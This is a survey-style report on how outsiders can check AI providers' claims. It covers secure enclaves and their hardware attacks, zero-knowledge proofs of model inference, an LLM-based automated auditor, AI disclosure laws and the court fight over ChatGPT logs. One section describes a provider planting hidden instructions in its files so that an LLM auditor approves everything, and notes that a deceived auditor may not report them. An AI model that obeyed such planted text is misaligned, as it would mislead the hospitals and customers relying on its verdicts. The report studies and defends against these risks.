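The enclave and the ordinary processor gave much the same scores, so the enclave did not distort the test. But the compressed model answered fewer knowledge questions correctly than the original, partly because of the compression and partly because it could take in less text at once. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit a compressed model and offer customers the full one, treating the audit as a valid approximation. The difference in knowledge scores counts against that. The similar rates of toxic answers are weak evidence that the models are equivalent, because each rate reflects only about a dozen toxic answers. A customer should insist that the audited fingerprint belong to the model that answers their queries.

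The prototype also depends on Amazon, which makes the enclaves and owns the machines. An auditor could repeat the test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers could choose which manufacturer to trust. This would make the score more trustworthy, but it would also increase the risk of a leak, since a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the weights or the questions.

### Private clouds for users' data

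Apple, Google and Meta already use similar hardware to process people's data. Each company's app automatically checks a server's attestation report before sending a request. Users still have to trust the app, and the check benefits them only if outsiders can find out what the approved software does. The three companies differ most in how much outsiders can find out about that software.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It publishes the software for each release in a public log, and the phone sends data only to servers running software from that log. Researchers can run the published software on their own computers, and Apple has released the source code of some security-critical parts. In late 2025 the builds were still not fully reproducible, so researchers could examine the finished programs but could not confirm that the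 programs were built from the published source code.

Apple also makes it harder to target a particular user. Requests pass through relays that hide the user's IP address and are run by other companies, Cloudflare and Fastly. If Apple or an intruder tampered with one server, they could not easily steer a chosen user's requests to it without the relay companies' help.

Private Cloud Compute originally ran on Apple's own chips in its data centres. In 2026 Google Cloud announced that it was working with Apple to extend the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and a Google security chip. Some of the underlying software will be open source, which should help researchers. But users whose requests are processed there will have to trust Intel, Nvidia and Google as well as Apple.

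Meta uses Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summarising messages. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed it and found serious flaws. The attestation reports included no fresh random number, so an attacker who had once extracted a server's key could have reused an old report indefinitely. Another flaw could have let a malicious server identify individual users by giving each one a different encryption key. Meta fixed the first flaw after the review.

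According to Gloria Z, the review particularly emphasized settings that the measurements did not cover. A program's behavior can depend heavily on the options it starts with, so if the chip fingerprints the program but not its settings, an attacker can turn off a protection without changing the measurement. Trail of Bits also rated the lack of reproducible builds a serious problem, because altering one instruction in one program could be enough to create a back door. Meta had made some progress on this by late 2025 but had not finished.

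Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 without publishing its source code, so outsiders depended largely on a review that Google had commissioned from the security consultancy NCC Group (2025). Ten consultants spent 100 person-days examining the overall design, the encrypted connections, Google's AI chips and the source code of one server. They found a timing leak that could sometimes link a request to a user, and three flaws in the attestation. NCC Group concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposure, unless the company as a whole decided to expose the data. This is reassuring for users who worry about a rogue employee, but not for those who distrust Google itself.

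The review also left out the phone apps and the AMD-based platform that isolates part of the system. An app with a faulty check could send data to a server it should have rejected, and NCC Group would not have noticed.

In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced that the service now has memory that stays on Google's servers and that users can access from different devices. Users need no promise about deletion when an enclave keeps nothing after a request, but once it stores memories, they have to ask who could recover the keys and whether deleting a memory removes every copy.

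Other providers are adopting enclaves. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing such a system. But the paper also reports that the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to other companies' models, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves.

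This does not show that anyone broke into Phala's enclaves, because a prompt can also leak from software that handles it before it reaches them. But a valid attestation report covers only part of a prompt's route. The hospital could run the same test by putting fake login details in a fictitious patient note and watching for attempts to use them.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have found flaws in enclaves for as long as manufacturers have sold them. Many are side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly. For example, another program on the machine may be able to infer what an enclave is doing from how long its operations take. Other attacks disturb the processor, for instance by lowering its voltage, until it makes errors that reveal a key. Manufacturers have fixed many of these problems with updates, so an attestation report should include the chip's software version, and users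 should reject versions with known flaws.

Even a perfect enclave lets an observer see when a request arrives, how large it is and how the enclave uses memory. If only one patient visited a clinic that afternoon, the time of a request might be enough to identify them.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025 several academic teams showed that a person with access to a machine could defeat Intel's and AMD's enclave protections by attaching a device between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The attacks worked because the chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way, which lets an observer recognise patterns. In some cases the researchers recovered the keys that sign attestation reports, and could then make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. They also used this to undermine Nvidia's protections.

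Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. Nvidia also says its enclaves are not meant to protect against sophisticated physical attacks. AMD did issue an update for a related attack called BadRAM, in which a tampered memory module misreports its size to the processor.

The manufacturers' position is consistent with their technical documents. They designed enclaves mainly to stop administrators and intruders who control a machine's software, and a cloud company can keep most of its staff away from the hardware with locked cages and cameras. But their position undermines the idea that a cloud company needs the manufacturer's help to read a customer's data. Trask and colleagues say that a provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, which is too strong a claim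 after the 2025 attacks. One of those attacks worked on the type of Intel enclave that Google used for the Gemini evaluation. There is no sign that Google attempted such an attack, but AVERI had to trust that it would not.

A provider can make physical attacks riskier and less useful. Apple takes X-ray and optical scans of its circuit boards during manufacture and compares them with reference images, then inspects a sample of servers after installing them. Routing requests unpredictably also helps, because an attacker who has opened up one server sees only the traffic that reaches it. These measures work against outsiders and rogue employees. If the hospital is worried about the company that owns the building, it needs an enclave in a building owned by someone else.

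### Verification between states

Governments that signed a treaty on AI would face a more severe form of the same problem. If two rival states agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would let foreign inspectors read the data in its computers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines whether hardware could provide that proof, assuming the computers also do secret military and intelligence work.

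In this scheme, each data centre would publish fingerprints of the models, code and data it uses, so that the state being checked could not change its records later. The other state would choose some of the fingerprints to check. The state being checked would then send the original material, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states had helped to build and guard. A program there would confirm that the material matched the fingerprints and run the other state's secret tests on it, and only the result would leave the building.

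The scheme depends on the first state publishing fingerprints of what its chips really did. To ensure this, Harack and colleagues propose either using the enclave features that some leading AI chips already have or adding devices to the data centre's network equipment to fingerprint all the traffic. A treaty could use both, so that cheating would require defeating two unrelated systems. In either case, both states would inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously to prevent physical attacks.

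An important advantage of the network devices is that they could use older, simpler chips that the two states manufacture together. AI chips are so complex that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it, and adding a feature to them would take years and might need the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort could produce the network devices in as little as several months, though they acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of using the devices on a large scale are still unclear.

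They judge that states could not verify rules for computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because weapons move around and armies will not open them to inspection.

Gloria Z is also fairly optimistic about enclaves, but describes the difficulties in more detail. A state that cheats on a treaty may control the data centre, employ skilled spies and influence the chip manufacturer, which makes it harder to guard against than a company that cheats its customers to save money. Other governments are also unlikely to accept attestation reports if every attestation key ultimately depends on a few American companies. Gloria Z suggests openly published chip designs as a partial answer, and some companies have begun to use them for security chips.

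Attestation also leaves out whatever happens outside the enclave. A machine could run an approved model in one enclave and a forbidden one in another, and the first enclave's report would say nothing about the second. Gloria Z estimates how much this could matter in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second. If the state hid 1% of that capacity, it would have 10^17 operations per second to itself. It would then reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty, in about 116 days:

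10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds

Inspectors would therefore have to account for almost all of a data centre's computing. They could compare the declared work with the building's electricity use and network traffic, which differ between training and answering users. They could also demand at random that a GPU quickly perform a calculation using the model it is supposed to be holding. A GPU that was secretly doing something else would have to load the model first and would answer too late. Nobody has yet shown that such methods can detect hidden work that uses only 1% of the computing.

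Gloria Z hopes that commercial demand for private AI will pay for much of the necessary engineering, since companies that sell private AI also need auditable software and better chips. But a company gains little by defending its product against a government that can physically enter the data centre, so states would probably have to pay for that protection themselves.

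## Proving a statement without showing the data

A hospital that checks an AI provider through a secure enclave has to trust the companies that made the chips. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. One party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that a statement about secret data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. However, the prover has to do far more computing, and the statement has to be exact enough to write as a computer program.

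### A proof about hospital wards

Suppose an inspector has a list of 20 pairs of infectious patients who must not share a ward. The hospital wants to prove that its plan for three wards separates every pair, without revealing who is where. They can proceed as follows:

1. The hospital numbers the wards 1, 2 and 3 in random order. For each patient, it combines the ward number with a long random number, runs both through a hash function, and gives the inspector the resulting fingerprint.
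2. The inspector picks one of the 20 pairs at random.
3. The hospital reveals the ward number and the random number for those two patients only. The inspector checks that they match the fingerprints and that the patients are in different wards, both numbered from 1 to 3.
4. The hospital renumbers the wards at random, and they repeat the procedure.

Each fingerprint is a commitment. It binds the hospital, which cannot find another ward number that produces the same fingerprint. It also hides the ward, because the hash includes a long random number. Without that number, the inspector could hash 1, 2 and 3 and see which one matched.

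If the plan puts even one pair together, the inspector has at least a 1 in 20 chance of catching it in each round. After 300 rounds, the chance of missing it is at most (19/20)^300, or about 1 in 5 million. The inspector learns nothing about an honest hospital's plan, because each round reveals only two different numbers in random order, which the inspector could have made up.

Practical systems replace most of this repetition with algebra. The prover usually derives the random choices by hashing its own commitments, which makes the choices very hard to manipulate. Anyone can then check the proof without contacting the prover.

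### From a model to equations

To prove that a model produced a particular answer, the prover first rewrites the model as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the statement to prove as:

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

Here *C* is the circuit, *x* is the prompt, *w* is the secret weights and *y* is the answer. Some steps in a neural network, such as replacing every negative number with zero, are hard to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the prover shows that each input and its output appear together in an agreed table of correct pairs.

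The verifier can check a calculation without repeating all of it. Much of a model's work consists of very large sums, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a method called sumcheck that reduces a sum of 2^*n* terms to *n* short rounds. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover replies with a short formula. A false formula and the correct one give the same result for only a few numbers, so a prover who lies about the total will almost certainly fail the check.

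The circuit works with whole numbers, whereas ordinary models use rounded decimals. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the rounding can change with the software, the order of the additions and the number of requests a machine processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even when set to always pick the most probable token. These changes in rounding are one reason. A single changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

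Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, the original and whole-number versions agreed on the most probable next token at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. A proof covers only the whole-number version, so the provider has to give customers that version.

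### "The model that scored X on this test is the model now serving you"

Customers have reason to doubt this claim, because a provider can save money by quietly substituting a smaller model, as Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, point out. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a company routing requests between providers could make the switch, as could an attacker. Anthropic and several outside researchers built a prototype called FlashProve to detect such substitutions. A complete check would have four steps:

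1. The developer commits to the model's weights and publishes the commitment.
2. An evaluator sends the test questions. The developer returns each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it.
3. The evaluator marks the answers and publishes the score together with the commitment.
4. When a customer sends a prompt, the provider returns a reply and a proof. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment in the evaluator's report.

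If every proof is valid, the same weights produced the test answers and the customer's reply. Schnabl and colleagues established the same link with signed statements from enclaves, but these proofs don't require anyone to trust a chip.

The proofs don't replace a double-blind evaluation. They hide the weights from the evaluator, but the developer still sees the test questions because it runs the model on them.

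The wording of the claim also matters. The same weights can behave differently under different hidden instructions or safety filters, so the evaluator and the customer should check that the proofs cover the same instructions and settings. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that cover hidden instructions and numerical precision without changing the provider's normal software.

Existing systems also differ in how much of a reply they check. According to Solberg, who built a competing system called Sable, FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, the most probable continuation of the preceding text, so a cheaper model that picks the same token would pass. An optional setting checks every token but applies a looser test. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. Sable proves every generated token, including the random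 choices and the decision to stop.

### What the proofs cost

Proofs for large models have become much cheaper. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. The table compares the two systems from November 2026, using figures from Solberg for Sable and from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, for FlashProve:

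| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token |
| Proving speed | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 110 tokens per second |
| Hardware | One GPU, up to 188 GB of main memory | One GPU, about 290 GB of main memory |
| Proof size | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Checking time | 19 seconds on one processor core | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one |
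| Cost relative to ordinary running | 41–50 times | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The relative overheads of Sable and FlashProve are not directly comparable. Solberg compares proving with running the whole-number model on Sable's own software, while FlashProve's baseline is widely used serving software. Sable is also unsuitable for secret models because, by Solberg's calculation, the weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to a model, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests.

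At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove 500 answers involving 1,024 tokens each in about 78 minutes, so a developer could easily afford to prove a test score. But proving every reply to customers would cost over 70 times as much as producing the replies, and few customers would pay for that.

Spot checks would make the second half of the claim affordable. If a provider proved one reply in 1,000, at 72 times the ordinary cost, its computing bill would rise by about 7%. If it substituted another model for 1% of replies, about 300 checks, spread over 300,000 replies, would have a 95% chance of catching it. The provider must commit to each reply before it learns which ones the customer will check. It must also prove the whole of each checked reply, since a one-token check could miss the substitution. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples within the model, proving only some of its layers, for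 models with up to 70 billion weights.

Some proof systems also depend on secret numbers generated during setup. Anyone who knows those numbers may be able to forge proofs, so *Seal, Then Sample* warns that its test setup is unsuitable for real use. Software errors are another risk. Anthropic's team used the proof checker Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

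Developers could in principle also prove how they trained a model, but the methods for this are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computing resources such proofs would need for language models by adding up measurements of individual operations on artificial data.

### The ZKMLOps framework

An auditor also needs a procedure for deciding what to prove and tracking the evidence. Scaramuzza and colleagues designed ZKMLOps for this purpose. In their example, a bank has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model, without revealing the model.

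The bank's staff first write down the purpose of the audit, the model, the chosen proof system and its weaknesses. The software then takes them through setup, key exchange, proof and verification, and checks that each step has the right files. The bank commits to the converted model and to an approved set of input data. Changing either invalidates the earlier proofs. The auditor receives the proof, the key for checking it and the two commitments.

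Scaramuzza and colleagues tested the framework on models much smaller than those behind chatbots. For a statistical model with 110 weights, proving took about 0.6 seconds with one proof program and 0.4 with another. Checking the proof took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. The framework's own administration took roughly half a second, about a third of the total time. Running the model without a proof takes 4.7 millionths of a second, so proving took roughly 85,000 to 130,000 times as long, depending on the program.

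They also tested five image classifiers with between 415,000 and 3.5 million weights. Proving took about 7.8 seconds for each, because the proof program padded all five circuits to the same size. This supports their conclusion that administrative overhead becomes negligible for larger models, but it provides little evidence about how proving time grows with model size.

Their test of spot checks is less convincing. They tried proving one decision in 1,000, but used only three runs of 300 decisions. For one model, the average cost was lower than with no proofs, presumably because no decision was selected for proof.

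Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs suit occasional audits of single decisions, while spot checks or enclaves suit continuous services. That seems reasonable given the resources each method requires, but they did not test the framework with a real bank or auditor. They also acknowledge that a bank could use the approved model when the auditor asks for a proof and another model for its customers, which they call the deployment integrity gap. Proofs sent to customers would close the gap for the decisions they cover, as would an attestation report from the machine that serves those customers.

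### A valid proof of a misleading claim

The hospital in the first example proved that it had a plan that would keep the patients apart, but not that the patients were in the wards it assigned. Similarly, a proof about a model shows that someone ran a computation on committed data, but not that the data was complete, truthful or lawfully obtained. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about programs that fetch information from the web. Cryptography can show which website a weather report came from, but not whether the report is accurate.

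Suppose a provider claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) of its conversations in September leaked a patient's details. It commits to a log of one million conversations and proves that an agreed program found 60 leaks in it, a rate of 0.006%. But a faulty server handled another 50,000 conversations without logging them, and 400 of those leaked details. Although the proof is still valid, because it covers only the log, the true rate is 460 in 1,050,000, or about 0.044%, well above the claimed limit.

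Customers could help detect the missing records. The provider would give them a signed receipt for each conversation and let them check that the committed log includes it. If about 5% of conversations were missing, checking 62 randomly chosen receipts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing conversation.

Receipts would not prevent the provider from adding invented conversations to the log. A million harmless fakes would halve the log's leak rate, and every real customer would still find their own records there. To rule this out, an auditor would have to compare the log with outside evidence, such as bills or network records. The proof also doesn't show whether patients had agreed to the use of their data.

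### Checks that depend on a physician or a laboratory

A program cannot answer every question about confidential data. In one example from *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants evidence for this conclusion but should not see the records, and the conclusion depends on a physician's judgement. In another example, a company wants to prove to a business partner that a secret drug molecule passes certain laboratory tests. The paper treats the physician and the laboratory as oracles, outside sources that answer questions but whose workings neither party can inspect.

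It proves that no method can verify every claim of this kind in zero knowledge, even if the verifier does as much work as the original computation or somewhat more. The drug example shows why. Suppose that no molecule passes all the tests. A cheating company picks a molecule at random, pretends that the laboratory passed it, and otherwise follows the honest procedure. Its messages are the same as those of an honest company whose molecule passed. The partner can tell the difference only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing what the molecule is.

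The result also covers debate, in which a second AI system challenges the first one's claims. A challenger that knows the secret could reveal it. If the challenger doesn't know the secret, it and the judge together are in the same position as the business partner.

Some private checks involving outside judgement may still be possible despite this result, because the proof assumes that test results are independent and random, whereas a chemist can often predict how similar molecules will behave. The result also does not affect claims that an ordinary program can settle, such as whether a committed model produced a reply.

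Signatures avoid the problem. The physician signs each medical question together with its answer. The AI system's operator keeps the signed questions and answers secret and proves in zero knowledge that they support the conclusion and that every signature is valid. The employer can check the proof quickly without seeing the records or questioning the physician. The cryptography requires only standard assumptions about hash functions, but the employer has to trust the physician to answer honestly and keep the signing key safe. The physician also sees the confidential data.

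### Automated auditors

A hospital might want to know whether a provider takes reasonable care to remove patients' names from its logs. That question is too vague to express as an arithmetic circuit, and the provider may not want a human auditor to read the logs. In Agentic Witnessing, Rowstron gives the task to a language model. The provider starts an auditor program in an enclave, and the program uses the model to examine the provider's files. The hospital sends questions to the program, which can answer only true, false, unsure or error.

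The program signs each answer, and a chain of fingerprints links the answers to the files the model read. The hospital receives no explanation. The program encrypts its full reasoning so that only the provider can read it, for instance to defend itself in court.

Rowstron tested a prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. A second language model divided broad questions into smaller ones for the auditor and turned the answers into a verdict. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. The verdict was that the code implemented the paper in 18 cases, partly implemented it in two, and did not implement it in one. When Rowstron supplied a randomly chosen wrong paper, the verdict was correctly no in all 21 cases.

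#### Errors

The system was less reliable on matters of judgement. Three questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers should not depend on which paper the system had received, but 18 of 63 (29%) changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. Rowstron reports a figure below 20%, which is true only if the total includes the two questions about the papers themselves.

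A separate coding tool with full access to the files disagreed with 11 of the original 105 answers. In one project, it found source files with no working code, although the auditor's answers had led to a verdict that the code was complete. The tool used the same Gemini model as the auditor, so the two may have made some of the same mistakes. Rowstron did not check every answer by hand.

The prototype also did not provide the intended privacy, because Rowstron simulated the enclave and sent the files to Gemini on Google's servers. A smaller model could run inside a real enclave, but it would probably make more mistakes.

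#### Manipulation

A dishonest provider could hide instructions in its files telling the auditor to approve everything. Rowstron accepts that filtering cannot reliably prevent this, because the auditor has to read the files. Instead, the provider must commit to all its files before the audit and sign the record afterwards, so a successful trick leaves signed evidence. But the hospital would need the provider's cooperation or a court order to read that evidence. The hospital could ask the auditor to look for hidden instructions, but a model that has already obeyed them may not report them. The 21 research projects were a poor test of this danger, because the researchers had no reason to deceive an auditor.

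#### Leaks through many small answers

Even one-word answers can reveal confidential data if someone asks enough questions. An answer with four possible values carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Rowstron suggests a limit of 40 questions per session, which caps the leak at:

40 × 2 = 80 bits

Whether this is safe depends on the secret:

| Secret | Number of possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
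| Date of birth within a 100-year period | 36,525 | 15.2 |
| Ten-digit patient number | 10 billion | 33.2 |
| Encryption key | 2^256 | 256 |

A single session could therefore reveal a patient's number and date of birth, which together need only 48.4 bits. Even with true-or-false answers, 34 questions would be enough to find the patient number. The first might be whether the number is below 5 billion, and each later question would halve the remaining range.

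Within one session, the limit protects an encryption key, as Rowstron argues. But four sessions could leak up to 320 bits, so the provider has to count questions across all sessions and all customers who might share their answers. Rowstron also proposes an extension in which the provider approves each question in advance. The provider would probably approve a question about staff access to the logs, and would reject one about the digits of a patient's number.

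## What laws, courts and regulators can bring into the open

Contracts, enclaves and proofs all depend on the provider's cooperation. If a provider refuses, outsiders have to rely on the law. Some statutes require developers to publish information about their models, but these disclosures reveal little. Courts can order a company to give its records to an opponent in a lawsuit, and regulators can demand to inspect them. Courts and regulators can therefore see much more than the public, but they often have to keep it confidential.

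### What developers have to publish

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially changed since 2022 and offer to Californians. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected the data and how it cleaned them. The developer must also state whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted works, and whether it bought or licensed the datasets.

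The California law has no explicit exemption for trade secrets, but the term "high-level" leaves developers a lot of discretion. xAI, which makes Grok, sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

The EU's AI Act requires a similar summary from developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template is more useful to chatbot users than AB 2013 because the developer must state whether it trained the model on users' interactions with its AI models or on data from its other services. This turns a common privacy promise into a public statement to a regulator. But the answer covers all users together, so a hospital can't learn from a "yes" whether its own patient notes were included.

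To protect trade secrets, the template requires little detail about licensed data and no list of individual works. For data collected from the web, large developers name only the top 10% of website domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. A developer that had collected text from ten million domains would name one million, and a small medical blog would probably not be among them.

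California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people, so the disclosures it requires reveal little about user data. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, which can keep the reports confidential.

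Under SB 53, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator can therefore compare the two versions later, which is not possible when a developer leaves something out of a summary.

| | AB 2013 | EU template | SB 53 |
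|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Training data | Training data | Catastrophic risks |
| What developers can leave out | Anything more detailed than a high-level summary | Individual works, smaller websites, most details of licensed data | Trade secrets and security details, with reasons |
| Who can enforce it | California's attorney general; in limited cases, people who have lost money | European Commission | California's attorney general |
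| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

None of these laws requires anyone to check a document before the developer publishes it. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. The AI Act's preamble says that the Commission's AI Office should not check training data work by work for copyright compliance.

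SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can enforce that prohibition. But it is hard to show that a company violated its safety framework if the framework is vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute was largely about how to read one ambiguous passage in the framework.

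### Published summaries and individual users

Shen and colleagues compare what these laws require with what people would need to know, and find a large gap. They distinguish several levels of disclosure:

| Disclosure | What a person could learn | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the data | Whether the training set contains any personal information | Yes, under AB 2013 and the AI Act |
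| Description of how the developer got it | Who supplied it, and whether people consented | Partly, under AB 2013, the AI Act and EU privacy law |
| Answers about individual documents | Whether the developer used a particular letter or book | No |
| Part of the data | What typical examples look like | In some cases, under the EU's Digital Services Act |
| All of the data | Everything the developer used | Not for the public |

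People who want to know whether a developer used their data need answers about individual documents (membership access). Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this access. The closest is the right to a copy of one's personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but a developer may reply that it cannot identify the person in a training set.

Effective enforcement of AB 2013, the California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, is doubtful. The law names no enforcement agency. It also sets no standard format, so the summaries are hard to compare. California's attorney general can sue under the state's general law on unfair competition, but the state has little expertise in AI. Private individuals can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money. An author whose book was used for training would have to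 show a loss caused by the developer's silence, not by its use of the book, and could not collect civil penalties.

Publishing a complete summary can also be expensive for the developer. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for training Claude on pirated books, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). A developer in a similar position might rather risk a $2,500 penalty per violation than publish evidence for a lawsuit of that size. Shen and colleagues think some developers could rationally decide not to comply.

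The comparison between summaries of training data and food labels is discouraging. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Summaries of training data are also harder to check, because an inspector needs the training data itself, whereas a laboratory can test cereal bought from a shop.

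### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

Lawsuits can produce much more detailed evidence, as a long dispute between OpenAI and the New York Times shows. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated them to users. OpenAI said publicly that this "regurgitation" was "a rare bug". Nobody could check how rare it was without examining ChatGPT's conversations.

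The fullest public account of the dispute is a motion that the Times and other publishers filed on 9 July 2026, asking the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). It quotes many orders and hearings, but it is one side's argument, and much of the evidence is blacked out in the public version.

The first disagreement was about training data. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training sets efficiently. The court therefore had OpenAI set up a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replied in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had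 asked for the change that caused this and only needed to run its searches again.

#### The preservation order

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI told customers that it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or businesses using the API with zero data retention.

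OpenAI challenged the order immediately. A court order of 16 May, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), summarises its arguments. OpenAI was already keeping tens of billions of chats, so it argued that the few it had destroyed could not significantly help the publishers. It also accused the court of disregarding users' privacy because of speculation about what the destroyed chats might contain. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

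The news organizations suing OpenAI allege that, after the New York Times sued, the company destroyed billions of consumer conversations because users had deleted them or switched off chat history. They also allege that it destroyed nearly all its API logs and compressed tens of billions of other conversations so that nobody could search them. OpenAI had promised users that it would delete many of these chats. It may have destroyed evidence by keeping that promise, which it had to break to obey the court. Providers that promise deletion should therefore state what happens if a court intervenes.

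The two sides also dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the order. The publishers allege that it kept deleting conversations, including some that both sides had already selected as evidence. In February 2026 Judge Wang said there was still an issue about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

#### From 120 million conversations to 20 million

The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. OpenAI objected to 120 million partly because each additional record would add to the cost of retrieving and processing the data, and it offered 20 million. The publishers accepted this as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

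OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang rejected this, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, and in November 2025 she ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to their claims about ChatGPT's output. Judge Wang found that they had not. Even if the figure were right, up to 2,000 conversations could be relevant. The conversations without regurgitation are also needed to calculate how often it happens.

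In a second objection, OpenAI (2025) described the sample as "20 million private ChatGPT user conversations" and argued that it was protecting people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The publishers called the privacy argument a pretext in a letter (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Judge Wang was also sceptical, writing that if OpenAI had never intended to hand over the sample, it should not have spent time and money removing identifying details from all of it.

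District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Judge Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his conclusion that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. He considered the privacy interest weaker than in a case about wiretaps, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. He noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence. OpenAI complained that Judge Wang had relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit.

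#### What 20 million conversations can show

Suppose that ChatGPT reproduces a long passage from a news article in one conversation in a million. A random sample of 20 million should contain about 20 such conversations. If reviewers find exactly 20, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 12 to 31, which corresponds to a rate of between 0.6 and 1.5 per million. Larger random samples would give these results:

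| Conversations in the sample | Expected cases at one in a million | 95% interval | Chance of missing an output that occurs once in 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 20 | 12–31 | 37% |
| 78 million | 78 | 62–97 | 2% |
| 120 million | 120 | 99–143 | 0.2% |

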